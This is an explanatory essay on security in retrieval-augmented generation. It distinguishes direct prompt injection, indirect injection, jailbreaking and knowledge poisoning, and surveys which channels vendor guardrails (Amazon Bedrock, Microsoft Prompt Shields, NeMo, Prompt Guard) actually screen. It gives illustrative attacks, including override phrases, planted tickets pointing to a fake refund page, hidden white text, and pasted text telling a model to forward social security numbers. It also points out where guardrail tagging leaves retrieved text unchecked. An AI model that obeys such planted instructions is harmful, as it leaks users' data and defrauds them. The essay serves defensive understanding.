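# Trust boundaries in retrieval-augmented systems: why retrieved documents and user messages need different sanitisation

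## How a retrieval-augmented system builds its prompt, and who can write to it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by fetching documents for it and including them in a language model's prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. Developers use RAG because a model's knowledge is limited to its training data and hard to correct, whereas they can update a collection of documents at any time. Search engines and customer-support chatbots are common applications.

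Text reaches the model through two channels, the user's messages and the passages the system retrieves from its document store. The people who wrote those passages may have no connection with the user or with the company that runs the system. Security engineers use the term "trust boundary" for the point where text written by one party enters a component that acts with another party's authority, and both channels cross one. Sanitisation means altering or removing parts of a text before the model reads it. It can be applied to either channel, but it has to target different things in each, because the user is entitled to give the model instructions and the writer of a retrieved passage usually is not.

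### From a file to an answer

The name "retrieval-augmented" comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020). They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages, or chunks, of 100 words each. A retriever picked the chunks closest to a question, and a generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, used them to write the answer. The system gave the exact expected answer to 44.5% of the test questions in the Natural Questions benchmark. The best model in their comparison that answered without retrieval had 11 billion parameters and scored 36.6%.

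Current systems still follow this basic design. Suppose a company that sells bookkeeping software runs a help-desk assistant, and a customer who was charged twice asks it how to get a refund for the extra payment.

Long before a user asks a question, an ingestion program copies in whatever the company wants the assistant to draw on: help articles, closed support tickets, some public web pages, the contents of a shared support inbox. Text extraction then turns the PDF files, web pages and emails into plain text. This removes formatting, including any that hid words from human readers, so white letters on a white background can come out as ordinary text. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that invisible instructions on a web page affected the model behind Bing Chat, whose sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page the user had open.

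The system then splits the documents into chunks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that chunk size is a compromise, because a large chunk obscures its main point and a small one breaks up the meaning. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The store keeps the vectors alongside the text.

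When the customer's question arrives, the system embeds it too and compares its vector with those in the store. In the system that Lewis and colleagues built, the weight of a chunk *z* for a question *x* was

p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) ),

where d(z) is the chunk's vector, q(x) the question's vector and the dot their inner product. Other systems measure the angle or the distance between the vectors. Many add a reranker, a slower model that re-orders the first candidates more carefully. The k best chunks go forward, with k often somewhere between three and ten.

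Both vectors depend only on text, so the score does not account for who wrote a document. Another customer's complaint about a double payment can outrank the official article on the subject because it is closer to the question.

The last step before generation is assembly. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the result as an "augmented query" q′ = (q, D_q), the user's question together with the set of retrieved documents, and the answer as y = G(q′), where G is the language model. The 2020 design did this differently in one respect that matters for security. Its generator took the question with one chunk at a time, and the program then combined the results:

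p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top k chunks.

A bad chunk could therefore shift the probability of an answer by at most its own retrieval weight, though a chunk that matched the question very closely might hold most of the weight. Systems now usually put all k chunks into one prompt, where a sentence in one chunk can comment on the other chunks, contradict them, or address the model directly.

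### The assembled prompt

With k = 3, the prompt for the double payment might contain the following, in this order.

| Part | Text | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | You are the support assistant of a bookkeeping-software company. Answer from the passages below. Never give one customer's details to another. | The company's developers |
| Saved memory | This customer pays monthly by card and prefers short answers. | The assistant, after an earlier conversation |
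| Document 1: help article | After a double payment, the second amount returns automatically within five working days. If it has not arrived by then, open a billing ticket. | An employee |
| Document 2: closed ticket | Same thing happened to me in January. The money came back once I sent a bank statement. | Another customer |
| Document 3: web page | Some banks list the pending payment and the final payment separately for a day or two. | A blogger |
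| User's message | You took my March payment twice. How do I get the second one back? | The customer |

The model can use this to answer that the second entry may be a pending payment, and that a real double payment is refunded within five working days.

The model receives its prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Chat templates*, a page in the documentation for a widely used Hugging Face language-model library, describes how that sequence is built. The application holds a list of messages, each with a role and some content. A template writes them out in order and inserts control tokens that mark where a message starts or who is speaking. Each model learns its own convention for these control tokens in training, and performs much worse with the wrong ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B share a base model, but Mistral's control tokens mark the start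 and end of the user's message, while Zephyr's name the speaker. OpenAI documents a similar conversion of system, developer and user messages into tokens for its gpt-oss models.

The marks are supposed to indicate authority as well as structure. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes their intended meanings. The developer's instructions, commonly called the system part, take priority over the user's messages. A user mark means that the text comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. A tool mark, which agents use for material such as web pages, means that the model should consider the content but never obey it.

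Hugging Face lists user, assistant and system as the common message roles, and retrieved chunks don't fit neatly into any of them. An application that uses only those three has to put its chunks inside one of them, so a stranger's support ticket reaches the model labelled as if the customer or the company had written it.

Even a correct label may not change how a model treats the text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A programmer can use a parameterised query to send a database a command and a value separately, and the database engine then cannot run the value as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training or marking can make it favour some of that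 text but cannot guarantee that it will.

### Who can write to each part

Only the company's developers write the instructions in the first row of the table. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who has never seen those instructions and has no access to the model's internals, but who can try unlimited queries and add text to the store. Adding text doesn't require a break-in, because any customer can file a support ticket or write a product review.

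Employees write the help articles, so a company has good reason to trust those articles more than the other documents, but the retriever does not separate the two. The typical store that Arzanipour and colleagues describe may hold pages from Wikipedia or Reddit in the same index as notes by a hospital's medical staff.

People who publish web pages can get their text into the prompt when the company indexes their pages or the assistant searches the web. They cannot be sure that the system will fetch their text, although Greshake and colleagues point out that ordinary search-engine optimisation helps. Email gives an attacker more control, because the sender chooses the recipient and the timing, and an assistant that processes incoming mail will read the message without anyone searching for it.

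Saved memory is unusual because the system itself writes it. If the assistant takes notes on a conversation that included a chunk with a planted instruction, it can copy the instruction into the notes. The instruction then reappears in later sessions as part of the assistant's own record, after the original document is gone. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023 for ChatGPT plugins that saved conversations together with the retrieved documents.

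The user's message is usually the simplest part of the prompt, but it can include pasted text that someone else wrote. The same paper cites an exploit in which a website slipped extra instructions into text that visitors copied, so that anyone who pasted the passage into ChatGPT delivered the attack themselves. A customer who pastes a suspicious email into the help-desk chat to ask whether it is genuine does something similar. The channel shows how a text arrived, which often but not always indicates who wrote it. A text's provenance is a record of both its author and its route.

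### Injection, jailbreaks and poisoning

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, building on examples that Riley Goodside had published the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to disregard the model's directions and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such a trick. Developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string, which Willison saw as a security problem. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases that exploits the same practice.

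These were direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions through their own message. The user is the attacker, and the victim is usually the company that runs the system. In an early case that Willison records, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to announce that it would overthrow the president. At the help desk, a customer might try to make the assistant reveal its hidden instructions or promise money that the company does not owe. The attack can also harm other customers if it makes the assistant disclose their conversations.

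In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read on someone else's behalf. They demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built with GPT-4. They list harms including stolen personal data, fraudulent links and distorted summaries, and describe an email assistant that could forward the planted text to new victims. They observed that some systems of the time did not apply their input filters to retrieved text.

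The user who asks the question is now usually the victim. If someone files a ticket containing instructions to send people to a false refund page, the customer with the double payment may lose his card details. He has typed nothing suspicious, so a check on his message finds nothing. As Ahmed and colleagues note, one planted document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, long after the attacker has gone. An attacker can also plant a ticket and then ask the question that retrieves it, in which case the user is not the victim. The victim may also be an organisation. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that the recruiter's screening system approves it.

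Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's built-in safety limits, for instance by placing a forbidden request in a fictional scenario. It doesn't need a developer's prompt or any documents. The attacker is normally the user, and the harm falls on whoever the forbidden output is later used against, or on the model maker's reputation. Willison (2024) objected to calling this prompt injection. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires someone to have joined trusted and untrusted text. But Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, both classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. A product that advertises protection against "prompt injection"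 may therefore cover only what users type.

Knowledge poisoning means planting documents in the store to change the system's answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to poisoned graphs and agents' memories. Unlike poisoning a model's training data, knowledge poisoning leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The attacker can be anyone who can get documents into the store, and the victims are the users who rely on the answers and the company that provides them. A poisoned document must rank high enough for the system to retrieve it and must then influence the answer.

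Knowledge poisoning and indirect injection overlap. A planted ticket that orders the model to recommend a certain website is both. If the ticket instead states, falsely, that the company refunds double payments only within 24 hours, it is only poisoning, because it contains no instruction. A detector that searches for commands will miss it, and it looks much like the genuine tickets around it.

Researchers have studied attacks that plant material before retrieval far more than defences that protect the document store. Xu and colleagues classified 135 works by the point in the pipeline where each mainly acts. Of the 64 primarily about attacks, 42 began by planting material before retrieval. Of the 56 primarily about defences, four acted mainly on the store itself, by checking what enters it, tracking where its contents came from or repairing it afterwards.

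## Why the same sentence can be legitimate in a message and illegitimate in a document

Suppose the customer who paid twice in March ends his message to the help desk with "Keep it short, and don't mention billing tickets," perhaps because he has already opened one. The assistant should do what he asks, since the answer is for him and the developer's instructions don't forbid it. But if the same sentence appears at the end of the closed ticket that another customer wrote, and the assistant complies, everyone whose question retrieves that ticket won't be told that opening a billing ticket gets a late refund processed. A detector that examines only the sentence must classify both cases the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

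### Who may give orders

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer, the user and soft defaults. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text come last and have no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information. The model should follow a user's request unless it conflicts with an instruction at a higher level. In one example, a user tells a car dealer's sales assistant to disregard its instructions and sell a car for a dollar, and the assistant should refuse. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described the same chain of command in March 2026.

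Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* makes much the same distinction. It says that Anthropic's model, Claude, should give weight to instructions from its "principals": Anthropic, the operator that builds a product on the model, and the user. Documents and search results are only "conversational inputs". If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but should not follow them directly. Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as these texts describe.

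On questions of fact, a document often deserves more weight than the user. If a customer writes that the company refunds double payments on the same day, the assistant should check this against the help article. Ahmed and colleagues go further and rank retrieved text above the user's message. In their framework, the developer and the documents can supply reference facts, but the user cannot. That makes sense for facts, but they also tell the model to refuse any instruction that conflicts with one from a higher tier. Read literally, this lets an instruction in a stranger's ticket override the customer's request, even though they describe retrieved text as reference data. A system needs to rank sources separately for facts and for instructions.

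*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines injection in terms of authority. It covers agents, systems in which a model also takes actions such as placing orders or deleting files. An indirect injection occurs when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A direct injection occurs when an authorised user's prompt conflicts with instructions of higher privilege, such as the developer's. A check on a message therefore has to compare it with the developer's rules, while a check on a document requires knowing where the document came from and what the user wanted. The same order to delete a file could be a clean-up that the user requested or sabotage by an outsider, and Siu and colleagues conclude that no defence can distinguish the two without this context.

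Users and developers can also give a document some of their authority. A customer might write, "Follow the steps in your help article and open whatever ticket I need." *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of indirect injection attacks, treats a source as trusted or untrusted according to the system's policy, regardless of document type. The user's task and the policy still limit which instructions from a trusted source the model may follow. In an example from OpenAI, a shop's developer includes a customer's saved preferences in quotation marks and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences ask for a thank-you line at the end of every answer and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The model should add the thank-you but refuse free shipping, even though the two requests are next to each other and have the same author.

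### What a detector's mistakes cost

A detector's mistakes also have different consequences on the two channels. As an illustration, assume that a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and catches 90% of attacks. On the user channel it checks one message per question, so it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. On the retrieval channel it may have to check ten chunks per question. If all ten are clean, the chance that it flags at least one is

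1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%.

Misses accumulate in the same way. If an attacker has got five poisoned chunks into the results, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

Both results depend on the detector's errors being independent from chunk to chunk, which is unlikely because ten passages from one manual resemble each other, as do five versions of one planted text. The two figures would fall to 1% and 10% if the errors always coincided, and rise to 10% and 50% if they never did. An attacker who can test texts on the same detector beforehand will plant only those that pass, so the 90% catch rate does not apply to them.

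Suppose the help desk gets 10,000 harmless questions a day, retrieves ten clean chunks for each, and uses a detector that wrongly flags 1% of messages and 1% of chunks. If it refuses every flagged message, it turns away 100 customers. If it drops every flagged chunk, it loses about 1,000 chunks across some 956 answers, most of which still have nine chunks to draw on. If a spoiled answer is as bad as a refusal, dropping chunks does less harm as long as fewer than one in ten of the dropped chunks contained something the answer needed. On these numbers, the company could use a more sensitive detector for retrieved text than for messages, but only if it still answers after dropping a chunk. If it refuses the whole question whenever one chunk is flagged, it turns away about 956 customers.

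A dropped chunk is harder to notice than a refusal, though. A customer who gets a refusal knows something went wrong and can rephrase the question or phone the company. But if the detector drops the help article and the answer omits the five-day rule, the customer may never find out. The article's text is also the same every time, so a detector that flags it once will probably flag it for everyone who asks about double payments.

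An attacker who types to the model can also try repeatedly, and five independent attempts against this detector would give him the same 41% chance of getting at least one through. But his failures can be tracked, and Ahmed and colleagues propose an alert for any session that sets off the checks too often within a short period. A planted document that gets past the detector needs no more attempts.

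Error rates from one channel are a poor guide to the other. Ahmed and colleagues report a false positive rate of 4.8% for their framework, which screens messages, chunks and answers. All the harmless samples in their dataset were user questions, so they didn't test how often the chunk scanner wrongly flags ordinary documents, such as manuals. If a detector wrongly flagged 4.8% of clean chunks, independently of one another, 39% of questions that retrieve ten clean chunks would lose at least one.

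### Commands that belong in documents, and lies that contain no command

Stripping all instructions from retrieved text is a stricter approach, but it can remove the answer the user needs. The help article tells customers to open a billing ticket if their money has not arrived within five working days, and without that sentence it doesn't answer the question. Manuals, recipes and safety notices consist largely of commands, and people look them up to find out what to do.

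A filter could try to remove only the commands that address the model and keep those for human readers. This can work for blatant attacks, such as a web page that opens by addressing language models and tells them to include a certain link. The distinction is harder to draw when the assistant can act. If the help-desk assistant can open tickets itself, "open a billing ticket" may be a step for the customer in one conversation and for the assistant in the next. OpenAI expects a coding assistant to follow the instruction files in a software project when a user asks it to add a feature, but warns that these files can also contain instructions the user would not want followed.

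Another possible test is whether untrusted text determined what the assistant did. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) measures how this test fails for agents that use tools. An agent's legitimate action can take its values from untrusted text, which makes it look like the result of an injection. Suppose the customer asks the assistant to fill in a refund form from his invoice. The amount, date and reference number all come from the invoice, as he intends.

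Removing commands also leaves false statements in place, such as a 24-hour refund deadline in a planted ticket. *ARGUS* (2026) presents a defence that audits whether an agent's action follows from the evidence it has read. The audit misses a forged invoice when that invoice is the only evidence available, because paying it does follow from the evidence. *ARGUS* classes this as a failure of data integrity and recommends signed records, checks on who issued them, and comparison with other records.

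Whether a false statement counts as an attack can depend on the task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) defines indirect injection by a source's authority over the decision the attacker is trying to influence. Suppose a buyer falsely claims that goods arrived damaged. If the agent must decide whether they were damaged, and the user has said that an inspection report settles the question, the buyer's claim has no authority over that decision. If the agent only has to report the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, the buyer is the right source, and the false claim is not an injection. In the paper's test cases, the user's request specifies which source settles the decision. Real users seldom specify this, so a deployed system has to get the information elsewhere.

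### Formal definitions of poisoning

Arzanipour and colleagues define poisoning by what the retriever returns. The attacker adds a set of crafted documents D_poi to the original store D, which produces the store D′ = D ∪ D_poi. For a chosen query q*, the attack succeeds if

R(q*; D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅,

where R is the retriever. In words, at least one planted document appears in the results.

They define a narrower version for attacks that respond to certain trigger words. The attacker chooses a set T of common words connected with the target topic, and the attack applies to every query that contains at least one of them. For such a query q, he looks for the text p whose vector is most similar to the query's:

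p* = arg max sim(E(p), E(q)), over all candidate texts p,

where E is the embedding model and sim the retriever's measure of similarity. As written, this fits the document to a query that has already arrived. An attacker who has to plant the document beforehand can only aim at the questions he expects, for instance the various ways in which customers might ask about a double payment.

Neither definition requires any effect on the answer. A planted ticket counts as a success even if the model reads it and ignores it, so training a model to ignore planted text would not improve a system's score. To compare defences, one can add the condition that the answer belongs to a set Y* of answers that the attacker wants:

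R(q*; D′) ∩ D_poi ≠ ∅ and G(q*, R(q*; D′)) ∈ Y*,

where G is the language model. The chance of success is then

P(retrieved) × P(wanted answer | retrieved).

Checking documents before they enter the store can lower the chance that a malicious one is retrieved. Role separation, which makes the model treat text according to its source, can lower the chance that a retrieved document produces the answer the attacker wants. A defence can lower one of these probabilities without lowering the other, so if an experiment reports only their product, readers can't tell which one fell.

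The ticket with the false refund deadline can satisfy all of these conditions, yet it is not an indirect injection by Siu and colleagues' definition. Two people evaluating the same product could therefore disagree about whether the planted ticket belongs in the test.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Computer security has a strict standard called non-interference, under which changes to an untrusted input must not change a protected output. Applied to the whole answer of a RAG system, it would require that

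G(q, D₁) = G(q, D₂)

for any two sets of retrieved documents D₁ and D₂. A system that met this standard would give the same answer whatever it retrieved, so retrieval would be pointless.

What developers want is weaker. The facts in a document should affect the answer, and its commands should not. If a program could divide the retrieved text into facts F and commands C, the requirement would be

G(q, F, C₁) = G(q, F, C₂).

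No program can reliably separate statements of fact from instructions, partly because some sentences are both. "The refund form has moved to a new address" states a fact and also directs customers to that address.

Parameterised queries let a database keep data separate from instructions because the database doesn't need to understand the values it stores. It only has to save a customer's surname or compare it with other surnames. David C points out that defences against other old attacks use a similar distinction between instructions and data. Some ARM processors, for example, tag memory according to its purpose and enforce the tags. In a RAG system, however, the model has to interpret a document to use it, and the attack works through that interpretation.

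David C therefore thinks that developers may never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they can fix SQL injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into misusing its own. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises limiting the damage they can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar view. It treats indirect injection as a way around authorisation, so developers need to ask what an untrusted text could cause the agent to do, as well as whether a filter can block the text.

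David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, who named prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. At the help desk, the assistant would lose access to the billing system for any answer that drew on another customer's ticket. That would prevent a planted ticket from triggering a refund, but it would often prevent the assistant from looking up the customer's own payment. It would also do little against false statements, because giving a wrong answer takes no special privileges.

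*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) is more optimistic about changing the model itself. It argues that the weakness arises because standard language models have no built-in notion of source authority, and it proposes an architecture that does. The application labels each piece of text with its origin. The model carries these labels through its internal computation, where they limit how strongly text from one source can influence the processing of text from another. The application can then designate a source as non-authoritative and have the model suppress it. If the design works, it could weaken David C's claim that models are inherently confusable, at least for commands. Retrieved facts would still be a problem, because the system can't suppress a help article and also answer from it.

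### When the sender did not write the text

Authority belongs to people, and the channel a text arrives through does not reliably show who wrote it. Users paste articles, upload contracts, and follow links that open a chat with a message already filled in. OpenAI also lets the user role in a prompt hold other material meant for the model, not only what end users write. The retrieval channel may return the customer's own earlier ticket, or a procedure that the support manager wrote for the assistant to follow. A system that trusts all messages and distrusts all documents will handle these cases wrongly.

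In another of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it for his team. The last line of the pasted text is an instruction to search his mailbox for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. The pasted text is in his message without quotation marks, so by the formal rules it would have his authority. OpenAI wants the model to infer where the pasted text begins, write the summary and ask him about the last line. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model correctly infers who wrote each part.

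The objection is sound, and labelling text by its author instead of its place in the prompt answers it. This takes much more work than marking one block as the user's and another as the documents'.

The ingestion program has to record who wrote each text and keep that record when it cuts the text into chunks. A support ticket contains the words of a customer and an employee, and an email thread quotes earlier messages, so a chunk of 100 words can easily include more than one author. The program has to either cut wherever the author changes or give the whole chunk the label of its least trusted author.

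The chat window can record whether the user typed, pasted or uploaded a text, or got it from a link, but it usually can't identify who wrote a pasted passage. The cautious default is to mark the author as unknown and let the user adopt the text explicitly, for example by writing "do what this letter tells me to do".

The labels also have to be hard to forge. Ahmed and colleagues insert theirs into the prompt as ordinary text, which an attacker could imitate inside a document. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in dedicated blocks where these are available, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON or XML. Those formats require the application to escape certain characters, which makes it harder for an attacker to fake the end of the document's block.

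A label is of little use if it disappears when the system summarises a document or saves a note. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) studies this problem in systems where agents pass work to each other, examining whether a claim that someone has authorised an action keeps the warning that nobody has verified it. To prevent this loss, a summary could inherit the label of its least trusted source, but then most of the system's saved notes might soon count as untrusted.

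Someone then has to decide what each author may do. Siu and colleagues represent this as a graph of permissions, in which one user can access her own calendar but not another user's. A help desk would need rules for facts as well as actions. The finance team could be the authority on refund deadlines and the customer on what happened to him, while the blogger would be an authority on neither. The model must also follow the labels, and experiments have found that models separate instructions from data incompletely.

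Complete labels would still not show which text the model acted on. Siu and colleagues say an ideal security check would need two functions, one to trace each text to its source and one to identify which text contained the instructions the agent followed. They acknowledge that the system does not record this information explicitly and would have to infer it from the workings of a neural network. After an incident, investigators may therefore know who wrote every chunk in the prompt and still be unsure whose instruction the model obeyed.

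An accurate author label doesn't guarantee that a document's content is trustworthy. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells the assistant to apply the security updates listed on his company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page, which now tells staff to switch off two-factor authentication and give administrator rights to outside accounts. The user meant to delegate authority to the page and had good reason to trust its publisher. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that the instructions contradict normal security practice and to ask before acting. A record of who made each edit might also reveal the tampering, unless the attacker used an employee's account.

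## What product documentation says is screened

A company that builds a help desk usually switches on an attack detector from its cloud provider or downloads a free one rather than writing its own. The manuals for these products show which channels the vendor intends each one to inspect, by default or as an option, but not whether the checks work. Vendors also rewrite the manuals, often without dating the pages, so a developer who depends on a particular setting should look it up again.

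### Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that developers use to call language models. They can attach a guardrail, a set of filters for content such as violence, banned topics, personal data and prompt attacks. Bedrock Guardrails does not screen user messages or retrieved documents for injection unless someone creates a guardrail with the prompt-attack filter and applies it.

AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines prompt attacks as "user prompts" that try to get around a model's safety training, override the developer's instructions or extract confidential information. It lists jailbreaks, prompt injection and prompt leakage, and defines each as something a user types, which leaves out planted documents. In its example of prompt injection, a bank customer tells the assistant that it is now a chef and asks how to bake a pizza. In its guidance on securing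 agents, AWS likewise calls user inputs "the primary attack vector".

The way an application calls the model determines how much of the prompt the prompt-attack filter checks. With the InvokeModel interface, the application can send the whole prompt as one text and put tags around the parts that the guardrail should check. Without tags, the prompt-attack filter checks nothing, although the other filters check everything. AWS requires tags because a developer's instructions often look like an attack. A developer's "You are a banking assistant" has the same form as a user's "You are a chemistry expert", so a filter that checked both might block the developer's text.

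That is a good reason to leave out the developer's instructions, but it doesn't apply to retrieved chunks, which a developer could also tag. However, AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives an example RAG prompt made up of the developer's instructions, search results from trusted documentation and a user's question, and suggests that only the question may need checking. If the help desk's developer copied this example, the guardrail would check the customer's question about his double payment but not the ticket that a stranger wrote.

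AWS has also published the opposite advice. Chaudhry's *Securing Amazon Bedrock Agents*, an AWS blog post on indirect injection reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, tells developers to tag retrieved content and text from outside services as if it were user input, so that the prompt-attack filter checks it too. Both the post and the user guide recommend a new random tag name for every request. With a fixed name, an attacker could close the tag early and put the rest of the text where the filter doesn't check it.

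Bedrock also has a ready-made RAG service, Knowledge Bases, which can retrieve the chunks and generate the answer in one call. Because Bedrock does the retrieval itself, it doesn't need tags to distinguish document text from other text. But AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data* says that guardrails apply only to the input and the generated response, not to the retrieved references. The sequence in AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* is consistent with this, since the guardrail checks the user's prompt, the knowledge base retrieves passages and generates an answer, and the guardrail then checks the answer.

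An older description conflicts with the warning. *Introducing guardrails in Knowledge Bases for Amazon Bedrock* (2024), an AWS announcement reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, states that the service adds the chunks to the prompt and then applies the guardrail before the model receives it. Taken literally, this means the guardrail also screens the chunks. The warning in the user guide is better evidence because it addresses this question directly, while the announcement only outlines a workflow. AWS may also have changed the service since 2024. A developer can check the current behaviour by putting a blocked word in a trial document and asking a question that retrieves the document but doesn't need the word in the answer.

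Checking the answer doesn't make up for failing to screen the retrieved documents. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a filter that compares the answer with the retrieved source to catch statements the model made up. If the source is a planted ticket with a false 24-hour refund deadline, an answer that repeats the deadline matches its source and will probably pass.

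In Converse, Bedrock's interface for chat applications, whether the guardrail checks a chunk depends on where the application puts it, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*.

| Where the application puts the chunk | What the guardrail checks |
|---|---|
| In the user's message, with nothing marked | The whole message, including the chunk |
| In the user's message, with only the question marked | The question |
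| In the system prompt, unmarked | Nothing in the system prompt |
| In the result of a tool call | Nothing in the tool result |

On InvokeModel, tagging the question turns on the prompt-attack filter. On Converse, the equivalent mark limits the guardrail to marked text, so a developer who marks the question to make sure it is checked stops the guardrail from checking the chunks. The page first says that the guardrail skips all unmarked text, but later gives an example in which a banned-word filter still checks some of it. The last row of the table matters most for agents, because they often fetch documents by calling a search tool.

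Because application developers add the input tags, one careless team can leave a gap that the company's security staff don't know about. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes a central setting that ignores these tags so that individual accounts can't use them to bypass the guardrail. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, AWS's announcement of the feature's general release in April 2026, called checking everything "the safer default" for organisations that don't want to rely on callers. The choice covers system prompts and user prompts, so it may not cover tool results.

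A developer can also screen chunks separately. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes prompt-attack detection that can run at any point, including after a tool returns a result. The service returns a score between 0 and 1 and leaves the response to the application. The help desk could score every chunk and drop the suspicious ones before it calls the model. However, the detector is still designed for prompt attacks as AWS defines them, and a planted sentence that politely recommends a false refund page might not resemble any of the three types.

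AWS's *Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline* also suggests checks for earlier in the process, which a company has to assemble itself. Its example is a document about downloading the company's software, to which an attacker has added a second link in white letters on a white background. The post suggests converting each file to a PDF, rendering the pages as images and reading the text back from the images, which removes text that a person couldn't see. A planted ticket with visible text would come through unchanged, so the post also proposes human review and a classifier trained on the company's own threats.

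### Microsoft's two shields

Microsoft has a separate detector for each channel. In November 2023 it released jailbreak risk detection, which examined users' prompts (Microsoft, *Announcing new tools in Azure AI*). On 28 March 2024 it announced that it was renaming the tool and adding a second shield for indirect attacks (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*).

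*Prompt Shields in Microsoft Foundry*, the current guide from Microsoft, lists four classes of user attack. The user may try to change the system's rules, insert a fake conversation, give the model an unrestricted persona, or use an encoding to get around the rules. The document shield looks for the same four and six more, which Microsoft defines by what the planted command is for:

- falsifying, hiding or promoting information
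- gaining access to systems
- stealing, changing or deleting data
- making the model unusable or blocking some of its functions
- defrauding the user
- spreading malware

The longer list includes commands that a user could legitimately give. Microsoft's example of an indirect attack is a sentence telling the model to announce on the company's blog that its security has been breached. But all six additional classes consist of commands, so they don't cover the ticket with the false refund deadline.

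The user shield scans user input. The document shield can scan user input and tool responses, so it covers documents that a user supplies or an agent fetches. On the Azure OpenAI service, though, Microsoft tells developers to put document delimiters around websites, emails and similar text in the prompt, because the check for indirect attacks can run only on delimited text. Coverage therefore depends on the developer marking the right text, as it does with Bedrock's tags.

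Microsoft lists "user prompt injection attacks" among the risks that its default safety policies address. The list does not include indirect attacks, and Microsoft describes the check for them as optional. A developer who keeps the defaults should therefore get screening of users' messages but not of documents.

Spotlighting, a preview feature that encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy, is also off by default. Microsoft's guardrails overview lists it as available for models but not for agents, though both shields are available for either. Microsoft has these defaults even though *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) names the theft of users' sensitive data as one of the most widely demonstrated effects of indirect injection.

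### NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is an NVIDIA software library that lets developers attach checks, called rails, to different stages of an application. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes input rails for users' messages and separate retrieval rails for documents and chunks.

NVIDIA's documentation lists content safety, jailbreak detection, topic control and masking personal data as common uses of input rails. For retrieval rails, it lists only document filtering and chunk validation. The stated purpose of retrieval rails is to let only trusted context reach the model, but a developer still has to decide which documents are trusted and which chunks are valid. The list for retrieval rails doesn't include a detector specifically for planted instructions. NVIDIA also says that input and output rails are the most common, which suggests that many applications have no retrieval rail.

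### Prompt Guard and the label that Meta dropped

Meta released a detector with a different rule for each channel, then dropped the distinction in the next version. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M*, from July 2024, describes a small, publicly downloadable classifier that screens text before it reaches a language model and sorts it into three categories. "Jailbreak" meant an explicit attempt to override the model's instructions or conditioning. "Injection" was broader and covered any command that seemed out of place or addressed a language model, such as a request on a web page to recommend one product above all others. Everything else was labelled benign.

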